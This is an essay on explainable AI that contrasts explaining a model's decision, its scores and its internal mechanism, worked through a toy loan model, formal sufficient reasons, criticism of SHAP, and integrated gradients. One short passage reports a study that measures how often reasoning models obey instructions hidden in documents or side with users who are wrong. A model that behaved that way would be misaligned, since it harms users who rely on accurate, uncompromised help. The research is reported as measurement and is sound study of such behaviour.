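# What an Explanation of a Model Should Explain: The Decision, the Scores or the Mechanism

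## Three things an explanation can be about

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training by fitting the function to examples. Banks use such models to screen loan applicants, and chatbots run on very large ones that predict text. Nobody writes down the rules these models follow, and nobody can work out a large model's rules just by reading its weights, because there are too many. Explainable AI (XAI) and interpretability are overlapping names for research that tries to explain what the models do.

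That research has produced many methods but little agreement. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, writes that the field now depends on surveys of surveys, and that several methods with attractive theoretical properties later failed basic sanity checks. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the methods differ because researchers want to explain different things, to different people, for different reasons. Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) applies both terms to XAI. A plainer name for the explanandum is the target.

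An explanation of a trained model can be about at least three things. The decision is the discrete outcome, such as the class the model picks, the token it emits or the action it takes. The scores are the continuous numbers the decision is based on. The mechanism is the internal steps and representations the model uses to compute the scores from its input.

### From input to decision

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) simplifies a neural model to a pipeline, x → h → y, in which inputs lead to hidden representations, which lead to outputs. This report splits y into scores and a decision, because a model produces a list of numbers before it makes a choice.

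The language model inside a chatbot has all the stages, and *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes them for a single step of text generation. The text so far arrives as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns the row into a grid of numbers with one line per token, and the model predicts the next token from the last line, called the hidden vector. A matrix with one learned row for every token in the vocabulary (typically tens or hundreds of thousands) then converts the hidden vector into one raw number, called a logit, for each candidate token. A logit may be negative and means little by itself, because the next stage depends on the differences between logits.

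A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of option i, and T is the temperature. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that a low temperature concentrates probability on the top token and a high one flattens the distribution. At T = 1, T drops out of the formula.

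The decoder, the procedure that selects the token, then either takes the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If it draws one, the scores alone don't determine the decision, and a complete answer to "why this token?" has to mention the draw. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an engineer can still make the run repeatable by fixing the state of the random-number generator, along with the weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment. They also show that the decision people care about may be an action rather than a single token. In a customer-support agent, a language model connected to tools, software parses a finished string of tokens into an action such as issuing a credit, and drawing a different token early on can lead to a different action.

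The question "Why did the model do that?" therefore has a different answer at each stage. These answers are hard to compare in a language model because so much happens at once. A very small model makes the comparison easy.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank approves or rejects loans on two yes/no inputs. Let x1 be 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not, and let x2 be 1 if the applicant has savings and 0 if not. (The labels only make the example easier to follow; nothing in the arithmetic depends on them.) The reject option always has a logit of 0. The approve option has the logit

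z = −1 + 2·x1 + 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and otherwise 0. ReLU is short for rectified linear unit, a standard component of neural networks. Since the rival logit is 0, z is also the margin by which approval leads, and the model approves when z is above 0. With two options and a temperature of 1, softmax simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Four kinds of applicant are possible.

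| x1 (income) | x2 (savings) | ReLU term | Margin z | Approval probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | reject |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 | approve |

The decision depends only on x1, since applicants get the loan if and only if they have a steady income. The score also depends on x2, savings. For an applicant with a steady income, savings raise the margin from 1 to 5 and the approval probability from 0.731 to 0.993. For an applicant without a steady income, savings change neither number.

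Suppose we ask why the model approved the applicant in the last row, who has both a steady income and savings. An explanation of the decision is that the applicant has a steady income, which was enough for approval. An explanation of the score must also include the savings, because the margin is 5 with them and would be 1 without them. An explanation of the mechanism is that income adds 2 directly, and a hidden unit that becomes active only when both inputs are 1 adds another 4. All three are true, but a loan officer who told the applicant "your savings counted heavily" would be right only about the score, since the model would have approved the applicant without the savings.

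The claim that the decision depends on x1 alone also rests on the rule that turns scores into decisions. If the bank required a margin above 2, only the applicant with both income and savings would be approved, so the decision would depend on both inputs even though the weights and scores in the table were unchanged. Savings would also matter if the bank drew its decisions at random from the probabilities, as a chatbot's decoder often does. An applicant with income and no savings would then be rejected about 27 times in 100, and an applicant with both less than once in 100. Changing the temperature, by contrast, changes the scores but not the decisions under the original rule. At T = 2, the approval probability in the second row falls from 0.731 to 0.622, and that applicant still gets the loan.

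### Attribution, baseline and functional equivalence

Much of the argument about targets uses a vocabulary that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) set out for one family of explanations in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They treat a network as a function F that takes n numbers and returns a number between 0 and 1. An attribution is a list of n numbers, each giving one input feature's contribution to F at the input in question. Their definition concerns the scores, because F returns a score, although they speak more loosely of attributing "the prediction".

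A contribution has to be measured against something. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what happens when the cause is absent, and they represent that absence with a single reference input, the baseline. For image classifiers they suggest a black image, which the network scores close to zero. In the loan model, the natural baseline is the applicant with neither income nor savings, whose margin is −1. The applicant with both has a margin 6 points higher, and an attribution has to divide those 6 points between income and savings. If the baseline is instead an applicant with income but no savings, the gain is only 4 points, and income gets no credit because the two applicants differ only in savings. The model still gives the applicant with neither an approval probability of 0.269, so that baseline is not blank in the way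 a black image is, and an attribution against it accounts only for the rise above 0.269.

Sundararajan and colleagues also supply the notion of functional equivalence. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs on every input, however differently they are built. The loan model has an equivalent of this sort:

z = −1 + 2·x1 + 4·x1·x2

This version multiplies the two inputs where the original passes their sum through a ReLU. Both give the four applicants margins of −1, 1, −1 and 5. They agree because each input can only be 0 or 1. An applicant with x1 = x2 = 0.5, if that were possible, would get a margin of 0 from the original and 1 from this version.

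Whether two models are functionally equivalent also depends on which output one compares. The shorter formula z = −1 + 2·x1 makes the same decision as the loan model for every applicant, but it is not equivalent when "output" means the score, because it gives the applicant with both income and savings 1 instead of 5. Two models can thus agree on decisions but differ in scores, or agree on both but differ in mechanism. Such differences can matter in large networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that of two models with identical input–output behaviour, one may rely on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Testers only observe agreement on the inputs they have tried, so they may not notice the shortcut until the model receives an unfamiliar input.

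### How philosophers divide the question

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that there are two possible things to explain in machine learning. Local methods explain one prediction of a trained model, usually by identifying the input features that made a difference to it. Global methods explain the whole model, by which Páez means the function it computes, mostly by building a simpler stand-in such as a decision tree. In the loan example, a local explanation covers one row of the table and a global explanation covers all four.

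Páez's division is independent of the distinction between decision, scores and mechanism. One can explain a single approval or the general rule for approvals, a single margin or the formula for every margin. Explaining the function still leaves the mechanism unexplained. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes the function, which is a model's profile of inputs and outputs, from the model that computes it. The ReLU version and the multiplying version of the loan model compute the same function in different ways. Räz also distinguishes what a person wants explained from what the explanation draws on, a difference that debates about targets tend to miss. A rejected applicant may not care about hidden units and still get the best answer from someone who has examined them.

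An applicant can also ask several questions about a single decision. Räz's list includes why the answer was no and not yes, which nearby inputs would have changed it, which input the model actually received, and which model the bank used. The difference matters in Buchholz's example of Anne, who believes that a bank turned her down because her salary was too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. Telling her "with a higher income you would have got the loan" may be accurate about the model, but it would not correct her false belief.

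Even specialists disagree about what the same methods explain. LIME and SHAP are widely used attribution methods. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among the inputs. Páez counts both as ways to explain a particular prediction. Karimi, who sorts questions into "What?" for data, "How?" for models and "Why (not)?" for decisions, puts them under "How?", next to research on internal mechanisms. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, lists LIME and Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantities behind SHAP, among explanations that identify mechanisms contributing to particular outputs. Barez and colleagues disagree with that placement because, in their account, such methods show which inputs matter but not how the model processes them. They are clearly right about the loan model, since a pair of scores for income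 and savings does not show whether the model adds, multiplies or uses a ReLU.

Yao's classification belongs to a broader view called explanatory pluralism, which holds that no type of explanation has primacy over the others. The argument starts from a theory of causation in which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probability of Y. On this theory, an explanation identifies a place where somebody could intervene, so the right explanation depends on what the asker wants to change. An applicant who wants a different answer next year needs to know about income. A bank that bases its interest rate on the approval probability needs to know how savings affect the score. An engineer who wants to stop the model from rewarding the combination of income and savings needs to find the hidden unit.

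According to Buchholz, the topic, audience and goal together determine which method is suitable. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, thinks the ultimate aim depends more on the setting than on the individual. In medicine it may be to save lives, and in law to establish who is responsible. *Explanation for Whom?* describes a developer and a regulator who study the same attribution plot and cannot agree whether it has explained anything, because they had different questions.

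Even with this kind of pluralism, some answers are unacceptable. Räz warns that explanation would become trivial if the person asking could freely decide what counts as a good answer. His example is an applicant who asks which small changes would reverse a decision. The applicant chooses the question, but the correct answer depends on where the model's boundary between yes and no actually lies.

Researchers have favoured each of the three targets. Those who work with formal logic explain the decision by looking for a smallest set of feature values that guarantees it whatever the other features are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines such a set, called a sufficient reason, for classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the scores by dividing the change from the baseline among the input features so that the shares add up to the whole, a property they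 call completeness. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that Barez and colleagues survey, explain the internal computation. They test their explanations by intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state and observing the effect on the output.

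## Explaining the decision

The plainest reason to explain the decision is that an applicant either gets the loan or doesn't, whether the margin is 1 or 5. Research on formal, or logic-based, XAI builds on this. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) argues that where decisions affect people or their safety, explanations need the rigorous definitions, rigorous computation and certified results that engineers already expect from formal methods. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, also starts from classifiers' decisions and looks for the conditions on an input that are sufficient or necessary for them.

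A second reason to explain the decision is that claims about it can be proved or disproved. "A steady income guarantees approval" is either true or false of the loan model, and anyone can find out which by checking the four applicants. "Savings contributed so many points to the margin" is true or false only given a convention for choosing baselines and dividing credit. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, complains that informal explanations can be consistent with several different predictions, which makes them useless in practice. If the features given as the reason for one approval also fit a rejected applicant, they can't have been the whole reason.

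Sufficient reasons don't have this defect. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) proves that two decisions which share a sufficient reason must be equal, because the reason guarantees the same decision for every input that contains it.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Take a classifier κ, which maps each input to a decision, and a particular input v. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if every input that agrees with v on S gets the same decision:

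for all x: if x_i = v_i for every i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without the remaining features failing to guarantee the decision. It is "smallest" only in this sense, since the same decision can have one sufficient reason with two features and another with one.

The contrastive counterpart is a smallest set of features whose change can flip the decision while all the others stay put:

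for some x: x_i = v_i for every i outside S, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, treat sufficient reasons as answers to "Why?" and contrastive reasons as answers to "Why not?". Contrastive reasons are more useful to a rejected applicant, and Marques-Silva connects them to actionable recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a different result. By definition, though, a contrastive reason only identifies features for which some change would alter the result, and the applicant may be unable to make that change, for example if the feature is age.

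Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, one could flip the decision by changing the contrastive features while keeping the sufficient ones that guarantee it. Under the stricter cutoff in the loan model, the bank approves only margins above 2. The applicant with both income and savings then has one sufficient reason for approval, {income, savings}, and two contrastive reasons, {income} and {savings}, since losing either would lead to rejection. The applicant with neither has two sufficient reasons for rejection, the lack of income and the lack of savings, and one contrastive reason, {income, savings}, since only changing both would reverse the decision.

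A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Because of the link just described, using contrastive reasons instead gives the same division. Huang and Marques-Silva stress that irrelevance is a strong verdict. Each sufficient reason can be written as a rule ("if income = 1, then approve"), and an irrelevant feature appears in no such rule that is free of unnecessary conditions. Any sufficient set that includes the feature remains sufficient without it, so by Occam's razor there are no grounds for mentioning it.

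### Dropping one feature at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, give a simple procedure for finding a sufficient reason:

1. Start with all the feature values of the input.
2. Leave one value out and check whether the remaining values still guarantee the decision.
3. If they do, discard that value for good. If some input with the remaining values gets a different decision, put the value back.
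4. Move on to the next value, and stop after trying each one once.

One pass is enough because if removing a value breaks the guarantee, removing it later, when fewer values remain, breaks it too.

For the loan applicant at (1,1), with the original cutoff of 0, the procedure starts with the set {x1 = 1, x2 = 1}. It can remove x1 only if everyone with savings gets the loan. The applicant at (0,1) does not, so x1 stays. It can remove x2 only if everyone with a steady income gets the loan. The applicants at (1,0) and (1,1) both do, so the procedure removes x2. This leaves x1 = 1 as the only sufficient reason, and x2 is irrelevant to the approval.

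Four applicants are easy to check by hand. For a neural network with many inputs, Ignatiev and colleagues translate each layer into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, then use a solver, a general-purpose program for such systems. At each step the solver looks for an input that keeps the retained values, obeys the constraints and gets a different decision. If it proves that no such input exists, the retained values guarantee the decision. This method takes one solver call per feature, though each call may be slow. Finding the sufficient reason with the fewest features can take exponentially many calls.

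### The dispute over Shapley values

The formal school has used these definitions to attack the most popular attribution method, SHAP. Its basis is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s as a way to divide a group's payoff among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and credit each with the change in payoff at the moment of joining. The credit depends on who came earlier, so average it over all possible orders. In symbols, with n players and a function v that gives the payoff of every subset S:

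φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over the subsets S that do not contain i, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lists the properties that make this rule attractive. The shares add up to the total (efficiency), players who contribute equally receive equal shares (symmetry), and a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing (null player). Only the Shapley value satisfies these properties together with a linearity condition.

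To apply the rule to a model, we treat the features as players and choose v. SHAP sets v(S) to the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* reported that, with this choice, exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one. It found these cases by a brute-force search of small Boolean functions, which left open whether the problem also occurs in functions with more features. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that such functions exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three.

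*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the clearest example, a regression tree with two yes/no features. A regression tree is a model that predicts a number by applying a series of tests to the input.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1,1), with output 1. Whenever feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1, whatever the value of feature 2. So feature 1 is the sufficient reason, and Létoffé and colleagues class feature 2 as irrelevant.

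For the SHAP scores, we need four averages, with all inputs equally likely. With nothing known, the average output is 3/4. With feature 1 known to be 1, it is 1. With feature 2 known to be 1, it is the average of 3/2 and 1, which is 5/4. With both known, it is 1. There are two orders:

| Order | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 3/4 → 1, so +1/4 | 1 → 1, so 0 |
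| Feature 2, then feature 1 | 5/4 → 1, so −1/4 | 3/4 → 5/4, so +1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The feature that fixes the output gets 0, and the other feature gets all the credit. The 1/4 is arbitrary. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) places the tree in a family with an adjustable number α, in which feature 1 always scores 0 and feature 2 scores α, so the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. The paper also finds the fault in models whose output changes only gradually with the input, so it does not depend on sudden jumps.

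A defender of SHAP can accept all this arithmetic. The score of 1/4 correctly describes average output. Someone who knows neither feature expects 3/4, and learning that feature 2 equals 1 raises that expectation by 1/2. Feature 1 raises the expectation in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so its score is 0. It would be a mistake to conclude from that 0 that feature 1 had nothing to do with this result, but Létoffé and colleagues point to earlier work that interpreted a score of 0 this way.

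The example also depends on a cutoff. A regression tree makes no yes/no decision, so Létoffé and colleagues count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance, which they set at 0.5. But 3/2 differs from 1 by exactly 0.5, so that tolerance would make feature 2 sufficient by itself, and therefore relevant. Their verdict that feature 2 is irrelevant holds for any tolerance below 0.5. This boundary error doesn't affect the general theorems, but it shows that whether a feature is irrelevant depends on which outputs someone has chosen to count as the same.

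Applying SHAP to a yes/no output removes the scores but doesn't settle the dispute. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* uses a classifier that returns x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0. At (1,0,1) the output is 0, and x3 is irrelevant because x1 is 1, yet x3 gets a Shapley value of 1/8. The output is already a decision, so the problem must come from averaging it over inputs where x1 is 0 and x3 does matter. Replacing the average with a single baseline input doesn't fix the problem either. Létoffé and colleagues give a model that returns 1 when x1 is 1 and 2·x2 otherwise. At (1,1), x1 alone fixes the output, but with (0,0) as the baseline, x1 gets a Shapley value of 0 and x2 gets 1.

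Létoffé and colleagues repair SHAP by keeping Shapley's formula and changing v. Their v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the decision and 0 if they are not, whereas the original v(S) is an average of the model's output. They prove that a feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the regression tree, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. They seem to me to concede much of the defender's point, because they locate the fault in the quantity that SHAP divides and keep the method of division.

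In the loan model, the repaired calculation for the applicant at (1,1) adds income and savings in each order. If income comes first, v rises from 0 to 1 and savings add nothing. If savings come first, v stays at 0 until income is added. Income therefore gets 1 and savings get 0 in both orders. This result is compatible with ordinary SHAP on the margin, which gives income 2.5 and savings 1.5. Those add up to the 4 points by which this applicant's margin exceeds the average margin of 1.

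For certain well-structured Boolean circuits, efficient algorithms compute ordinary SHAP scores exactly, but computing the repaired scores is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Létoffé and colleagues also offer a compromise that takes less computation, called sSHAP, which gives the existing SHAP tool a yes/no output for whether the decision matches the one for the input being explained. They tested SHAP and sSHAP on every possible input to six small decision trees. By their count, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 inputs, and sSHAP never did. However, sSHAP is not guaranteed to avoid this error, because it still averages, as the example with x3 shows.

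### What a guarantee leaves out

A decision can have more than one sufficient reason, and a person who hears only one may draw the wrong conclusion. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, illustrate this with a different loan rule. The lender approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has a bank balance above 50,000. An applicant aged 30 who wants to study, with a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000, meets all three conditions, so the sufficient reasons are {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}.

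The order in which the step-by-step procedure tries the features determines which of these it returns. If it tries age and purpose first, it removes both, then removes the credit score and returns the balance. If it tries the balance and credit score first, it returns age and purpose. An applicant who receives the second answer can't tell that the credit score would have been enough, or that being 20 would not have changed the decision.

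Listing every reason solves this when there are three but not when there are thousands, and *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) notes that the number of sufficient reasons may be exponential. For classifiers in a suitable logical form, a single formula called the complete reason can still represent them all compactly. Biradar and colleagues instead condense the reasons into one number per feature. Their simplest index counts the reasons that contain the feature, so all four features here get 1. Another, the Deegan–Packel index, weights each reason by one over its size, so credit and balance get 1 while age and purpose get 1/2 each. I find the second more sensible in this case, because credit suffices alone and age does not. But choosing between the indices reintroduces the kind of convention that the proof-minded approach was meant to avoid.

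Computing time is a more practical obstacle. Formal methods began with small models, and recent work has extended them towards larger image classifiers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) works with simplified versions of the network and refines them as needed, which cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image benchmarks compared with the standard procedure. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) goes further by discarding many pixels at once. It can't test pixels separately and discard all those that pass, because two pixels may each be dispensable when the pair is not, like the credit score and balance of an applicant with nothing else to offer. FAME therefore calculates an upper bound on the damage a batch of pixels could do together, and discards the batch only if the decision would stay the same even in that worst case.

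On a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 seconds for VERIX+, the previous best method. FAME's explanations averaged 322 pixels, compared with 338 for VERIX+. Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs.

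These guarantees are narrower than the one for the loan model. Each unfixed pixel could vary from its actual value by at most 0.01 in the traffic-sign experiments and 0.05 in the experiments on handwritten digits. This proves that slight changes elsewhere in the picture cannot alter the decision, but not that the 322 pixels would produce the same decision in an entirely different picture. The bounds are also conservative, so some of the retained pixels may be irrelevant. Even with a proof, 322 separate pixels are hard for a person to understand as a reason.

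Formal results for language models are even more limited. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether a circuit, a small part extracted from a model, makes the same task decision as a reference program on every input in a declared domain. It explicitly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end. Its researchers built models to suit the verification after methods that search for circuits in finished models had failed.

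The last limit, which more computing power cannot remove, is that the explanation doesn't show how close a decision was. The loan applicants at (1,0) and (1,1) receive the same explanation, a steady income, though the first cleared the cutoff by 1 point and the second by 5. Only the second would clear the stricter cutoff, and the first could not have learned this from the explanation. An engineer checking the model for fragile decisions would also want to know the margins.

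Formal methods can recover the difference if they change what they explain. Marques-Silva extends the definitions to numerical outputs by allowing a tolerance, as in the regression tree. If we ask what keeps the margin of the applicant at (1,1) within 1 point of 5, the sufficient reason becomes {income, savings}. The logic therefore isn't limited to yes/no decisions, but it does need a yes/no question, which someone has to choose before the proof begins.

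### What a language model decides

Unlike a loan model, a language model that draws its words at random has no obvious decision to explain. For an ordinary classifier, the complete set of input features is always a sufficient reason, and a smaller one can be sought by removing features that aren't needed. With random sampling, even the complete prompt may not guarantee any particular output. The same happens if the bank draws its loan decisions at random. Even the applicant with both income and savings is occasionally turned down, so no set of features is a sufficient reason for approval.

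A model often makes different decisions when given the same prompt repeatedly. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) tests four open-weight reasoning models for behaviours such as refusing a request, obeying instructions hidden in a document or siding with a user who is in the wrong. It samples ten responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not in others. Even ten identical outcomes don't establish that a model always makes the same decision, because a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time would be absent from all ten responses about 60% of the time.

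One can restore sufficient reasons by treating the model as deterministic. One way is to assume greedy decoding, but the explanation may then describe a model that nobody uses. Another is to treat the state of the random-number generator as an input, since Hydari and Iqbal showed that fixing it makes a run repeatable. Many sufficient reasons will then include the random draw, which is accurate but tells an investigator little about why the model tends to behave as it does.

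Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one decision. A single token is usually too small a unit, as the customer-support agent showed, but two whole answers with the same meaning can differ in every word. Researchers usually replace the answer with a number. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sums the log-probabilities of a generated answer's tokens, which scores that exact wording, and attributes the sum to the words of the prompt. Naudot and colleagues measure how similar the output from a partial prompt is to that from the full prompt, and divide the similarity among the parts of the prompt. They also show that the shares may not add up to the total if the model generates a fresh answer for each step of the calculation, because terms that should cancel come from different random draws. Storing and reusing the first answer for each partial prompt makes the shares add up again,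 but the explanation then applies to one particular set of draws.

For safety purposes, the natural unit is the behaviour or action, such as complying with a request or issuing the refund. This requires a rule for sorting the model's texts into behaviours. Kortukov and colleagues used a second language model to judge refusals, but for hidden instructions they looked for a telltale string, and for siding with the user they looked for one of two abbreviations in the final answer. The sorting rule has the same role as the bank's cutoff, so changing it may change the decision even when the model's text stays the same.

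A decision of this kind also takes time to form. To find where in a response it forms, Kortukov and colleagues cut the response off after each sentence, let the model finish it ten times from each cut and recorded how often the behaviour followed. In one example from a refusal test, the model complied in 70% of continuations if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% if it began "Alright, so I need to". No user would regard that difference in wording as a reason for helping or refusing. *Thought Branches* (2025) concludes that a single chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, is not enough to interpret such a model, and that researchers have to study the distribution of chains that could have followed the prompt.

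One can still ask a formal question about the decision, such as which parts of the prompt are enough to keep the probability of compliance above 90%, whatever the other parts contain. Whether the probability is above 90% has a yes/no answer, and in principle that answer has a sufficient reason. But 90% is a cutoff on a probability, so the explanation is of a score rather than of the model's decision.

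## Explaining the scores

Scores show how close a decision was, and a bank that wanted a person to review its near misses would need them.

Sundararajan and colleagues, whose 2017 paper is the founding text for explaining scores, applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They expected specialists to consult the attributions when a grade was in doubt.

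Scores also change gradually, so researchers can measure effects that don't alter the decision. A very small change to an input nearly always leaves the decision the same but usually moves the score a little. An engineer can likewise see a margin shrink from 5 to 1 between two versions of a model while every decision stays the same.

Finally, a score allows partial credit. Suppose any 300 pixels of a picture are enough to identify a traffic sign. No single pixel is then necessary, and a sufficient reason includes some pixels and omits others more or less arbitrarily. An explanation of the score can give each pixel a small share of the credit.

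### Requirements for an attribution

A method that hands out shares needs some test of whether the shares are right. Sundararajan and colleagues first considered empirical tests. One can alter the pixels with the highest attributions and see how far the score drops, but the altered picture may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. One can also check whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object, but the background sometimes matters, as a leaf did in their picture of a butterfly. They could think of no test that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or the altered data, so they wrote down properties that a good method should have:

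- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Dummy: if the function does not depend on a feature at all, that feature gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.

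They also required implementation invariance, which means that functionally equivalent models get identical attributions.

The gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes, fails the first requirement as a measure of importance. Their example is F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so it gives the only feature no importance, although increasing that feature from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1.

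In the loan model, by contrast, the gradient overstates the change in the margin. At (1,1) the margin rises at a rate of 6 for income and 4 for savings. Both features went from 0 to 1, so multiplying each rate by the change gives credits of 6 and 4, which add up to 10, but the margin rose by only 6. The total is too high because the hidden unit was inactive for the first half of the path from (0,0) to (1,1), so the margin rose more slowly there than at the end.

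### Integrated gradients

The remedy is to add up the gradients along the way. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, so that the position at time t is x′ + t(x − x′), with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the score changes along this line at the rate

dF/dt = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the change at that moment. Adding up a feature's term over the whole journey gives its attribution:

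IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The attributions of all the features sum to the integral of dF/dt from 0 to 1, which is the total change, F(x) − F(x′). The model may have kinks, as networks with ReLUs do, as long as the line crosses them and does not run along one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give max(x1, x2) as an exception. The line from (0,0) to (1,1) runs along the function's kink, so the gradient the method needs does not exist anywhere on the line.

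In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and the user checks that the attributions add up to roughly the right total.

The line from the baseline applicant at (0,0) to the loan applicant at (1,1) passes through applicants who could not exist, such as one with half an income and half the savings, which is exactly where the hidden unit becomes active.

| Part of the line | Rate for income | Rate for savings | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
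|---|---|---|---|---|
| t from 0 to 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| t from 1/2 to 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | | 4 | 2 |

The credits add up to 6, the rise in the margin from −1 to 5. Shapley values with the same baseline give the same answer. If income comes first, it earns 2 and savings earn 4. If savings come first, they earn nothing and income earns 6. The averages are 4 and 2. (The 2.5 and 1.5 given earlier for this applicant came from a comparison with the average applicant.)

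Savings therefore earn a third of the change in score, although they have no part in the decision.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently. For min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, which is the smaller value along the path from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each feature half. They admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

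### Which methods meet the requirements

A path method accumulates the same terms along any route from the baseline to the input, not just a straight one. In the loan model, going to (1,0) and then to (1,1) gives income 2 and savings 4, while going through (0,1) gives income 6 and savings 0. Completeness fixes the total at 6 but not how it is divided. Depending on the route, savings can be assigned anything from 0 to 4, even if neither feature ever decreases along the way.

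Sundararajan and colleagues state that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They took this theorem from Eric Friedman's 2004 work on cost-sharing, the problem of dividing a project's cost among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Friedman's proof relies on the facts that, in cost-sharing, extra demand never makes a project cheaper and nobody pays a negative share. A network's score, however, can fall when a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. The four axioms then do not exclude paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem does not cover.

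A method can satisfy all four axioms and still give income a negative score in the loan model, where income never lowers the margin. One such method takes a strange route through the model. It adds income, then savings, removes income, then savings, and adds both back in the original order. Each input's score is the sum of the changes in the margin when that input is added or removed. For income, the changes are +2, −6 and +2, for a total of −2. For savings, they are +4, 0 and +4, for a total of 8. The two scores still sum to 6.

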